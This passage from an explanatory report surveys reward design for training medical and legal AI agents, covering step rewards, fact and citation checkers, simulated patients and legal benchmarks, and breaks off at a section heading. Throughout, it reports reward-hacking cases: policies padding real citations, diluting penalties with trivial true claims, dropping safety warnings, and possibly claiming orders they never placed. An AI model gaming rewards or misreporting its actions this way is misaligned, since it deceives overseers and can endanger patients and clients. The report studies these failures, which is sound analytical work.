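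A judge applies the relevant criteria to each step, and the algorithm compares the step with others taken in a similar situation. The advantage of step $k$ in attempt $i$ is

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + 0.05\,A_{i,k}^{P},$$

where $A_i^{O}$ depends on whether the final answer is right and $A_{i,k}^{P}$ on the quality of the step. A poor search can therefore receive less credit than a good appraisal in the same attempt.

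Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 on seven medical benchmarks. The table gives their average accuracy:

| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer and one score for the whole process | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer and a score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

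A single process score hardly helped, so most of the benefit came from crediting the right steps. More than half of the larger model's gain over the final-answer reward came from one benchmark, medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On another benchmark, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. The larger model also remained weak at reviewing its decisions, scoring 19.1 out of 100, compared with 9.0 for the original model.

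Developers who want one reward for a whole chain of reasoning must decide how to combine the step scores. Fan, Pu and colleagues used a separate model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, then took the lowest estimate as the reward. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their average is 0.67. Adding seven easy steps that score 0.95 raises the average to 0.87, but the lowest score stays at 0.2. When the researchers trained a policy on the average, the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell.

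Using the lowest step score as the reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four medical tests from 63.5% to 74.0%, while rewarding agreement with the majority raised it only to 67.1%. In both cases the model trained on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers, but the gains from the step reward carried over to other datasets.

Mu and colleagues instead compare the reasoning with a graph of medical findings and conclusions, much like LEGIT's trees. They reward the reasoning for the concepts it includes, the links it makes between them and the size of its largest connected set of correct links. If a chain has four links and the reasoning misses only the second, it scores 0.75 for links but 0.5 for connection. Reinforcement learning with this reward and rewards for the answer and format raised accuracy on open-ended cases from 28.7% to 31.6%. The graphs come from Gemini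 2.5 Pro's explanations, which the researchers kept only if the final answer was correct. Flawed reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer could therefore become part of the standard for good reasoning.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The main objection to these rewards is that a policy's written reasoning may not have produced its answer. In *Med-RLVR*, the early experiment with medical exam questions, the policy learned to state its answer before justifying it. A judge of reasoning could give full marks to a good justification even if the policy chose the answer because of a superficial pattern in the question.

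Training data can add to this problem. Li and colleagues' reconstructed arguments relied on statutes and expert instructions given to the model. Because users rarely supply such material, the researchers had another model remove all mention of it and present the information as the writer's own knowledge. A policy trained to imitate the edited arguments learns to present statutes as if from memory, even though the model that produced the arguments was given the text.

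Rewarding the trace can also teach a model to make its reasoning look better without improving it. Hu and colleagues tested this with the auxiliary reward for real statutes, which measures the share of citations in the trace that match actual law. If two of three citations are real, the share is 0.67. Repeating a real citation nine more times raises the share to 0.92 without improving the argument. When this reward stayed on throughout training, the average share rose from 0.54 to 0.93, and the number of citations per answer rose from 3.2 to 12.5. The score for applying the right law barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. When the software could switch the reward off, answers averaged 4.3 citations and the score for applying the law reached 0.681.

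In both LEGIT and FaithMed, policies rewarded for their reasoning gave more correct answers than policies rewarded only for the answer, so they learned more than how to present their reasoning. But this does not show that the written steps caused the better answers, since training may also have changed how the policy chooses an answer before it writes anything.

Legal∆'s reward links the reasoning to the conclusion more directly, because reasoning that does not raise the policy's confidence in its answer receives a lower reward. However, a trace can raise that confidence just by stating the answer early. *C-MIG* (2026), a method for clinical diagnosis, measures the likelihood of the answer with a separate model that stays fixed during training. The policy therefore cannot increase its reward just by becoming more confident, but a trace that reveals the answer could still score well.

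A written argument can also be useful however it was produced. Lawyers can check a court's published reasons without knowing how the judge reached the decision. A housing adviser could check the policy's argument for the tenant in the same way, but the parent of a feverish baby usually could not check its medical argument. If the policy relies on a shortcut, a sound argument in one case is also weak evidence that its argument in the next will be sound. For example, a policy that treats every fever as mild may give good reasons for keeping an eleven-month-old at home and then give similar reasons for a five-week-old.

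Developers can test whether the reasoning affects the advice by editing the reasoning before the policy writes its advice. If the reasoning describes a five-week-old baby who needs hospital care, they can change the age to eleven months and revise the steps that depend on it. If the policy still recommends hospital care, those steps probably had little influence on the advice.

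## Checking facts and citations during training

A well-reasoned answer can still contain a wrong dose or cite an overruled case, and training on a rubric can make such errors more common. According to *Baichuan-M3*, Baichuan's medical model M2 made up details partly because it added rarer clinical details for small gains in score once its answers met the common criteria. Each extra detail might match a criterion, and a false one usually doesn't lower the score unless a criterion forbids it. Adding a detail can therefore raise the expected score even when the model has only a 60% chance of getting it right.

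### From a reply to a list of verdicts

For the next model, M3, Baichuan added a fact checker alongside the rubric judge. A small model splits the reply into claims. Each claim must make sense on its own, so "give it every six hours" must be rewritten to name the medicine and the patient. The small model also drops duplicates and fragments too vague to check.

GPT-5 was too slow to find claims during training, so Baichuan trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, compared with 30.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. The policy receives no penalty for false claims among the 27% that the small model missed, because they are never checked.

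Next, an agent searches authoritative sources, such as clinical guidelines, until it decides it has enough evidence for a verdict. It labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

### Two caches and a wrong dose

One training step can produce thousands of claims, and checking each one with a search would be slow and expensive. Replies to the same question share many claims, so Baichuan stores the verdicts in two caches. The first reuses a verdict when two claims have identical wording. The second converts claims into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and reuses a verdict when two embeddings are close enough. As the caches filled, the share of claims they covered rose from under 40% to about 80%. Outside searches fell by about 85%.

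Baichuan warns that the second cache may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. Suppose two replies recommend paracetamol four times a day for a 9 kg infant. Reply A gives each dose as 15 mg per kilogram, or 540 mg a day, which is within the usual limits. Reply B gives 45 mg per kilogram, or 1,620 mg a day, which could damage the child's liver. The sentences differ by one digit, so their embeddings may be almost identical. If so, both doses get the verdict for whichever was checked first, and either B's overdose counts as supported or A's correct dose counts as refuted.

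To deal with this problem, Baichuan relies on a later step that groups similar claims within a reply. That step also groups claims by their embeddings, so it could confuse the same two doses. It also cannot correct a wrong verdict from the cache. A safer cache would reuse a verdict only if the numbers, units and patient's age also matched exactly.

### Combining the facts with the rubric

The simplest way to use the verdicts is to subtract the share of false claims from the rubric reward. Baichuan found two weaknesses in this method. The policy can lower the share by adding true but trivial statements, or it can become so cautious that its answers are no longer useful. M3's reward is therefore

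$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k x_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric reward and $x_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is refuted or uncertain, and 0 if it is supported. The software keeps only one claim from each group of paraphrases. The weight $w_k$ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the reply, and Baichuan intends it to make errors in the main advice cost more.

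The factor $\lambda$ depends on the rubric reward:

$$\lambda = \sigma\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.20}\right).$$

Since $\sigma$ keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the factual penalty is almost zero for replies with a low rubric score and nearly full for replies with a high one. Baichuan wanted the policy to learn to give useful answers before the full penalty applied.

| Rubric reward | λ | Total reward if 10% of claims fail | Total reward if 50% fail |
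|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

A reply with a rubric reward of 0.75 can thus contain a dangerous dose with almost no penalty. In the last column, the reply with the highest rubric reward has the lowest total reward, so the policy could gain by meeting fewer criteria instead of correcting its facts. However, replies in which half the claims fail should be rare.

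In the paracetamol example, suppose both replies have a rubric reward of 0.90 and contain ten claims of equal weight. If the checker flags B's dose, B earns 0.90 − 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.81, and GRPO favours A. If the cache marks B's dose as supported, both earn 0.90 and the pair provides no training signal. If B also makes one more useful point that raises its rubric reward to 0.91, training reinforces the overdose.

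Even a correct verdict may have little effect on the reward for a long reply. Baichuan's small model extracted about 47 claims on average, so one failed claim would lower the reward by only about 0.02. The weights do not solve this, because they are based on similarity to a sentence in the reply, which is a poor guide to how much harm an error could do. A developer could instead give much larger weights to claims about doses and emergency advice.

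### What the fact checker achieved

Baichuan trained three copies of an intermediate model, each with a different reward. With the rubric reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. (This rate counts a refuted claim as one error and an uncertain claim as half an error.) Adding a fixed penalty for false claims reduced errors but severely lowered the HealthBench score. With the new reward, the hallucination rate fell to about 3.5% and the score was about 66.5. Baichuan changed the grouping, the weights and $\lambda$ together, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

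The finished models compare as follows:

| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without fact checking in training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Fact checking nearly halved both kinds of error and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. At M3's rate, a reply with 40 claims would still contain about one that the checker refutes. The test used nearly the same checker as the training, though GPT-5 extracted the claims and fresh searches replaced the caches. Errors that this checker tends to miss could therefore go unpenalized in training and uncounted in the test.

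Baichuan also compared M3's claims with what seemed to be the model's internal knowledge. After training with the fact checker, 44.9% of its refuted claims matched errors in that knowledge, a larger share than before, so M3 contradicted its knowledge less often. Baichuan concludes that the training taught M3 to stay within its knowledge and added few new facts. The company also describes the remaining errors as mostly honest mistakes, although less than half of the refuted claims matched errors in M3's knowledge.

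### Four checks on a legal citation

Suppose the reply to the tenant cites a court decision to show that the repair clause is void. A checker has to confirm four things:

| Check | How it could fail | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | The policy invented it | A search in a complete database |
| The citation points to it | The volume and page belong to another case | A comparison of name, volume and page |
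| It says what the reply claims | The decision concerns a shop lease | Reading and interpreting the passage |
| It is still good law where the tenant lives | A later court overruled it, or it comes from another state | Later decisions, current statutes and the tenant's location |

The first two checks alone would miss many real errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

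**Existence and location.** A program with a good database can do most of the work of checking that a cited source exists and is where the citation says it is. Checking only the format is not enough. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model with a reward based partly on the number of citations, and every case name they extracted from its test answers passed their format check. They conclude that developers must look cases up.

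Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted citation errors into excerpts from American appeal briefs and tested whether AI agents could find them. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. An agent using GPT-5 found every invented case and every mismatched case name, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers.

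Case-law databases also lack some cases. CourtListener was missing about 10% of the citations in the original briefs. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the genuine citations that the database could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. If a training reward treated every missing case as invented, the policy would learn to favor citing famous cases, even when a little-known local decision fits the tenant's situation better.

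Checking whether a cited decision supports a claim requires a grader that can read the decision. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model configurations on real citations, some of them altered. The models detected 93% to 100% of the citations that led to an unrelated case. When a citation led to the wrong page of the right case, they detected the error only 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% of the time in lawyers' briefs.

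In one example, the text quotes a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the cited page is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a sentence that it said was on the page. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the text included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A text search would have caught many of these errors, so developers should not rely on a model judge to check quotations.

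Paraphrased claims are harder to check. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning accepted 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and rejected 13% of valid citations. If these errors were random, the average difference in reward between good and bad citations would shrink to about 47% of its full size. But the model tends to accept any page on the same subject, so a policy could learn to cite cases that are related to a claim but don't support it.

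Model judges also tend to choose an answer when none is right. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five statements described the cited case. When he replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these", six language models picked a wrong statement 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, did so 30% of the time, but it also rejected the correct statement in 26% of the questions that included it. Accepting only answers on which two different models agreed halved the number of wrong citations. A developer could use the same rule in training and give no reward when the models disagree.

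**Current validity.** CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. Lawyers check this with commercial citators, whose editors track how later courts have treated each case. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, report that citators miss or mislabel many negative treatments. They asked language models to classify 239 later treatments, for example as overruling a case or only limiting it. The best model classified 79% correctly and found 70% of the treatments that had invalidated a case. Experts accepted more than one detailed label for 19% of the treatments.

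Even when a model has the later decision, it may fail to identify which cases that decision overruled. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly named all the overruled cases 73% of the time. GPT-5 did so for 82% of the decisions since 1954, but for only 35% of those before 1882. Newer models may well read better, but they still need the later decisions and statutes, and information about where the tenant lives.

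### Evidence from legal research systems

Commercial research systems have larger databases, but they also misstate cases. Demir cites an evaluation in which such tools gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of queries. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes asking Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools about the insanity defence. The tools gave plausible answers but often misstated the cases they cited.

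Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports more favourable results from a comparison of three legal AI products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. All four systems scored higher than the lawyers, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that they finished within four points of one another. The systems did worse on questions that covered several jurisdictions.

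These results can both be right, because the studies tested different products on different tasks, and the lawyers in the Vals test also made mistakes. For training, however, the reward requires a reliable check of each citation, which a high average score does not guarantee.

### Conflicting and outdated sources

A checker that searches for evidence relies on good sources agreeing. British advice limits a child to four doses of paracetamol in 24 hours, but American packaging allows five. The checker could therefore mark "up to five doses a day" as supported or refuted, depending on which source it finds first, and the cache would then apply that verdict to later replies. None of Baichuan's three labels is for disagreement between sources. Recording the country and date with each claim would resolve this case, but not a dispute between experts in the same country.

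Because M3's reward treats uncertain claims like false ones, it also discourages true statements about rare diseases or new treatments when the agent finds little evidence for them. The agent can avoid some of this penalty by describing the uncertainty, since a source can support a claim such as "The evidence for this treatment is weak."

Stored verdicts also become outdated. If a new statute changes the tenant's rights, a cache from an earlier training run would keep rewarding the old answer. Developers can delete old verdicts before a new run, but a model that has already learned the old rule will need to search for the current law when it answers.

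### True statements that do not help

A fact checker scores true statements as correct even when they are irrelevant to the question. M3's reward removes paraphrases, but adding different true claims still dilutes the penalty for false ones. If two of ten equally weighted claims are false, $R_{\text{fact}}$ is −0.20. Adding ten irrelevant true claims of the same weight changes it to −0.10. Citation checks have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues found that their policy earned more reward by repeating real statutes.

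An omission can be more dangerous than a false claim, and checking individual claims cannot detect it. Suppose a reply tells the parent of a feverish five-week-old that 38 °C counts as a fever, that the baby needs regular feeds and that light clothing is best. Every statement is true, so the factual penalty is zero, but the reply doesn't tell the parent that the baby needs to see a doctor at once.

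The penalty can even encourage such omissions. Suppose a reply makes ten equally weighted claims, including the warning to seek care, and the checker mistakenly labels that warning uncertain. The penalty then reduces the reply's rubric reward from 0.90 to 0.81. If removing the warning lowers the rubric reward by only 0.01, the shorter reply has no failed claims and earns 0.89.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats omissions and unsupported claims as separate problems. To find an omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should contain. It can take that list from the original document when checking a summary, but for advice, an expert has to decide which facts matter, such as the need for urgent care or a tenant's court date.

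## Rewarding a whole consultation or case file

Some facts that good advice depends on are missing because nobody asked for them. A parent of a feverish baby may not mention the baby's age, and a tenant may not mention an eviction notice. An agent that can ask questions, order tests or open documents can find these facts, but its developers then have to reward a series of choices instead of a single reply.

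### Which turn earned the reward

Suppose a policy talks to the parent for five turns:

1. It asks the baby's age and learns that he is five weeks old.
2. It asks for the temperature, which is 38.6 °C.
3. It asks the baby's age again.
4. It asks whether the baby is hard to wake, and he is.
5. It tells the parent to go to hospital now.

A judge gives the whole conversation a score of 0.9. **Credit assignment** is the problem of working out how much each turn contributed to that score. GRPO skips this step and gives every turn the same advantage. If three other attempts at the same case score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, this attempt has an advantage of +1.41, which applies to all five turns, including the repeated question. If the attempt that scored 0.3 asked excellent questions and then gave bad advice, training discourages both the questions and the advice.

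Many of these errors cancel out over time, as lucky guesses do. But a single final score doesn't penalize repeated questions, so training does little to stop the policy from asking them.

### Simulated patients

Training also requires something to answer the policy's questions. Developers use a patient simulator, a language model that plays a patient from a script, because records of past consultations contain no answers to questions the doctor never asked.

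*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes the simulator for Baichuan's earlier medical model. Each script combines medical facts from real, anonymized records with a personality type and a social background. Extroverted patients ask about treatments, for example, and patients with little money often resist expensive ones. Large models played these roles well but cost too much to run during training, and smaller ones made three kinds of mistake. With the feverish baby, they could look like this:

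| Mistake | What the simulated parent does | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Information leakage | Mentions the baby's age when asked about the temperature | The policy earns reward without learning to ask |
| Factual inconsistency | Says five weeks, then five months | The policy may lose reward for correct advice |
| Failure to end properly | Leaves before the key question, or keeps talking after the diagnosis | The score reflects a broken conversation |

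Baichuan divided the simulator into three parts to prevent these mistakes. One part writes replies in character, another checks them against the script for leaks and contradictions, and a third ends the conversation when a set event occurs, such as a diagnosis. It was still hard to make a simulator both realistic and reliable. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 the psychological details, it played the characters better but disclosed more irrelevant personal information and followed the medical record less closely. Baichuan reports that its own, smaller simulator avoided most of this loss of reliability.

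The next model, *Baichuan-M3*, uses a passive simulated patient. This is less realistic, but patients who took the initiative had made conversations unstable and hard to reproduce. Reproducibility keeps GRPO's comparisons between attempts fair. If one of four simulated parents happens to volunteer the baby's age, that attempt may score highest by luck, and training then reinforces everything the policy did in it.

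In 75% of M3's training conversations, the policy starts a new consultation. In the other 25%, it takes over after a prewritten exchange in which the patient has asked a question, often an anxious one about how serious the illness is. The simulator does not see this exchange, because it might copy the patient's style and stop being passive. The policy therefore practices only with scripted interruptions.

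### Separate rewards for questions, tests and diagnosis

M3's training splits a consultation into four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing laboratory tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, so a wrong diagnosis does not cancel the credit for good questions. A conversation moves to the next stage only if a checker scores it above a threshold. This keeps early mistakes out of later training, but it probably gives the policy little practice in recovering from a poor patient history.

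Baichuan also reduces the credit for individual faulty turns. The advantage of turn $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R$ is the score for the whole conversation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores in the group. The factor $\gamma_j$ is 1 for a turn without faults, about 0.1 for one with a serious fault such as repetition, and about 0.9 for one with a slight fault such as stiff wording. If a turn has several faults, only the worst one counts.

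In the five-turn example, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.212. The advantage of the repeated question falls from +1.41 to −2.40. If the question about waking the baby were stiffly worded, its advantage would fall only to +0.99.

Because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ leave out the penalties, the method also penalizes a fault that every attempt shares. Suppose all four attempts repeat a question, and the penalized scores for that turn are 0.09, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03. If GRPO compared these scores only with one another, the repeated question in the best attempt would have an advantage of +1.41. Under Baichuan's formula, all four have advantages between −2.40 and −2.69.

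Slight faults are penalised more heavily as the attempts' scores get closer together. If the four attempts later score 0.88, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, a stiffly worded turn in the best one has an advantage of −5.1. Baichuan considers this a sensible order of learning, with serious faults first and style later. However, if the checker wrongly flags a turn at this stage, that error also has a large effect.

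Baichuan compared this method with two simpler ones. Ordinary GRPO with one final score steadily raised the rubric score, but the policy repeated itself more. Lowering the reward for the whole conversation when the policy repeated itself fixed the repetition, but the questions no longer followed logically from one another. Penalizing individual turns reduced repetition and kept the questions in a logical order.

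The finished model scored well on ScanBench, Baichuan's own test of 303 cases from 12 hospital departments. The test has three parts:

- **Questions.** GPT-4.1 checks how many of about 29 points per case the model uncovers from a standardized patient. M3 scored 74.9, GPT-5.2-High scored 62.5, and experienced hospital doctors scored more than 20 points below M3.
- **Tests.** The model chooses from 38 kinds of examination, and missing an essential one costs more than missing an optional one. M3 scored 72.1.
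- **Diagnosis.** A program compares the answer with the correct entry in an international classification of diseases. M3 scored 74.4.

M3's largest lead over the doctors was in identifying urgent risks, where it scored 75.8 to their 40.1. But a checklist of 29 points favours long, thorough questioning. A doctor who recognizes the illness after eight good questions loses credit for the questions left unasked, whereas M3 had been rewarded in training for taking complete histories.

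### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

M3's formula penalizes bad turns, but it gives all faultless turns in a conversation the same credit, however much they reveal. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, instead reward each question for the facts it brings out. They split exam cases into single facts and showed the policy only some of them. After each reply from a simulated patient, the policy writes down what it now understands, and a checker looks for facts that were missing before. The information gain of question $t$ is

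$$\text{IG}_t = \sum_i w_i\,(u_{i,t} - u_{i,t-1}),$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is 1 if the policy's notes contain fact $i$ after question $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that fact.

The weights are based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. The software adds the facts in many random orders and averages how much each one raises the log-probability of the correct answer. Suppose the policy gives "go to hospital" a probability of 0.1 at first, and 0.8 when the input says that the baby is hard to wake, is not feeding, or both. Removing one sign from the full list leaves the probability at 0.8, so a method that drops one fact at a time would value both signs at zero. With random orders, whichever sign comes first adds $\ln 8 = 2.08$ and the other adds nothing. Each sign comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley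 value of 1.04.

Ding and colleagues then convert these values into positive weights that add up to 1. If the case also contained a useless fact with a Shapley value of zero, its weight would be 0.15, compared with 0.42 for each of the two signs. The policy can therefore earn some reward by asking about useless facts.

When the final answer is right, the questions also share part of the reward for it, in proportion to their information gain. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on American (MedQA) and Chinese (CMB) exam cases:

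| Method | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| Imitation of selected conversations | 52.6% | 51.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with a final-answer reward | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Imitation, then ProMed's reward | 55.6% | 59.3% |

Asking questions made the untrained model do worse on MedQA, so the ability to ask useful ones does not come automatically. ProMed's advantage over the final-answer reward was clear on CMB but within the margin of error on MedQA. Two smaller models gained between about 1 and 5 points. The trained policy also asked too many questions. On a general test, it correctly treated only 34% of clear questions as needing no follow-up, compared with 48% for the untrained model. ProMed's reward has no penalty for asking a question, although each one takes time from a parent with a very sick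 baby.

Developers can score other steps in a similar way. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) scored an agent's search queries. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, designed the method for fields such as finance but tested it on general-knowledge questions, with one query per question. They call the reward "dense" because it gives partial credit, not because it covers many turns.

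In their method, experts grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades. The researchers turn the explanations into four criteria, such as preserving what the user wants to know, and a judge applies them during training. The reward combines the judge's score with an automatic measure of how well the search worked.

| Reward | Groups with any difference in reward | Answer in the top three results |
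|---|---|---|
| No rewriting of the question | – | 71.9% |
| 1 if the search finds the answer, otherwise 0 | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Partial credit for search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Partial credit and the experts' criteria | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Partial credit gave GRPO far more to learn from, but without the experts' criteria, the trained policy did no better than using the original question. The full method scored 6 points higher than the simplest reward, but only about 2 points higher than using the original question.

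### Orders that can harm a patient

A hospital agent may also place orders, and a dangerous order does harm even if the final message is sound. Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, built a simulated emergency department with 3,987 linked records and 24 tools for tasks such as reading a history, ordering a drug or transferring a patient. Its 195 tasks have 2,255 criteria, of which 515 are critical to safety. The reward for a run is

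$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent fails any safety-critical criterion,} \\ \text{share of all criteria met} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that meets 10 of 11 criteria earns nothing if it also gives a blood thinner to a patient who may have a tear in the aorta. A program can check criteria like this by searching the log of orders, without a judge.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
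|---|---|---|
| Met every criterion | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Met every criterion in all three attempts | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Failed a safety-critical criterion | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Met every criterion in multi-step workflows | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The strict rule is especially harsh on long tasks. If a workflow has ten safety-critical steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, only 35% of its attempts earn any reward. The rule can also penalize minor and serious failures equally. In some workflows, missing an insurance approval check can lose the agent as much reward as placing a lethal order.

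Dent did not train a model in HealthCraft and warns that its reward is not ready for training. A program rechecked 264 of the judge's verdicts against the log and reached a different verdict on 63. In 46 of those, the judge had credited an action that was not in the log, so a policy might learn to claim that it had ordered a test when it had not. Faults in the environment can also distort the reward. After Dent fixed six software bugs, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.264 to 0.546, while Claude's fell from 0.730 to 0.634.

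Dent also added ten tasks in which the right choice is to withhold a treatment. The models met 92.9% of the criteria, many of which forbid one particular action. Dent expects training on these criteria to teach a policy to avoid the listed mistakes without improving its general judgement. The simulation also doesn't model the passage of time, so a patient with sepsis does not get worse while the agent reads records. A policy trained there could learn that delay is harmless.

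### Case files in law

Lawyers often find the missing facts in documents. The legal AI company Harvey has published the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), a set of more than 1,200 tasks that involve such work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). In each task, the agent receives a short instruction and a client's file, and must produce a document that a senior lawyer could review. The median task has 7 source files and 57 criteria, according to *Parthenon Law* (2026).

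In one task, a fictional software company is about to be sold for $458 million. The agent must find which of the company's contracts have special terms for a change of owner, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. The data room contains eight important contracts and other files that may be irrelevant. The 57 criteria cover nine planted issues, including their severity, the money at stake and what the company should do.

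LAB counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Harvey reports that the best model completed 7.1% of tasks in May. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a November test on 120 unpublished tasks, Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.1% of tasks and met 96.3% of the individual criteria. These two completion rates are not directly comparable because the software and some criteria changed between the tests. In the November test, GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria but completed only 16.3% of the tasks. If Argon missed criteria independently, it would complete about 12% of tasks with 57 criteria, so the missed criteria are probably concentrated in certain tasks.

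As training rewards, these two measures would have the same drawbacks as strict and summed rubrics. A memo could lose its whole reward for one wrong date, or lose very little for overlooking a contract.

Companies have already trained agents on this kind of work:

- Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* reports that GLM-5.1 went from meeting 85.3% of LAB's criteria to 91.3% after reinforcement learning and changes to the agent's software.
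- Harvey used reinforcement learning on long legal tasks to turn Kimi K3 into its own model, Tenet. Fireworks' *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* reports that Tenet completes almost twice as many unseen LAB tasks as Kimi K3 and also improved on agent benchmarks outside its training.

All these results come from companies involved in the training, and LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) notes that a market participant built the benchmark. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent with Applied Compute* warns that a capable model can exploit weaknesses in the grader, the rubric or the surrounding software.

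Harvey also looked for steps associated with success. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, and agents that skipped the review completed 1.2 points fewer. If a developer rewarded the checking step directly, a policy could earn the reward with checks that don't actually examine the draft.

When research isn't limited to a fixed file, the agent has to decide when it has found enough. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 American legal questions. An answer counts as a success only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources check out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a success rate of 42.9% when it could search and 8.7% when it could not. Across all models, the success rate was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities and 29.9% on the rest.

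Opus needed about 12 turns per question, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 and answered 15.5% correctly, so rewarding each search would assign credit poorly. Assigning credit may become harder in larger collections. *Recursa* (2026) describes a newer part of LAB in which agents search 9,288 files from 266 matters at a fictional law firm.

Other environments simulate the people in a case. *J1-EVAL* simulates clients and court participants, and the agent must draw out the facts over several turns. In *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 44.5 on legal knowledge in J1-EVAL but 26.2 on consultations. *LegalWorld* (2026) follows a lawsuit from the first consultation through a second trial. Every model it tested was weaker at arguing in court than at drafting documents.

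### Learning the simulator's habits

A policy trained on simulated people may learn how the simulator behaves instead of how patients and clients do. M3's passive patient rarely volunteers anything and answers from a consistent script. A real parent may misread the thermometer, and a tenant may be too embarrassed to say they have stopped paying rent. Training with only accurate answers gives the policy no incentive to check them.

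Ding and colleagues tested part of this risk by changing the patient simulator after training. Their policy scored 55.6% on MedQA with the simulator used in training, between 56.2% and 57.2% with three other language models as the simulator, and 58.2% when the simulated patients had varied personalities. The policy had therefore not become dependent on one model's quirks. But all these simulators were language models answering from prepared facts, and the researchers acknowledge that real patients may behave differently.

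HealthBench offers some evidence from outside the simulator. M3's largest gains over M2 were in seeking and using context, which Baichuan attributes to the consultation training, but other differences between the models could also explain them. HealthBench also grades one reply at a time, so it doesn't test how M3 would handle a whole consultation with a real patient. Offline scores can be misleading too. T-Tech's favoured the worse customer support agent.

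Developers could compare simulator transcripts with real consultations by counting how often people volunteer facts, contradict themselves or leave early. They could also have actors play the same patients, as medical schools do in examinations, and check whether the policy that does best with the simulator also does best with the actors. Actors follow scripts too, so they would still need a supervised trial with real patients or clients.

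## When to answer, hedge, refer or decline

Even a policy that asks good questions will sometimes lack information it needs. The parent may not own a thermometer, or the tenant may live somewhere whose housing law hardly appears in the training data. The policy can answer anyway, express doubt, refer the user to a professional, or decline. Training makes whichever of these earns the most reward more likely, so the developer has to decide how much to reward each one.

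### The confidence at which an answer pays

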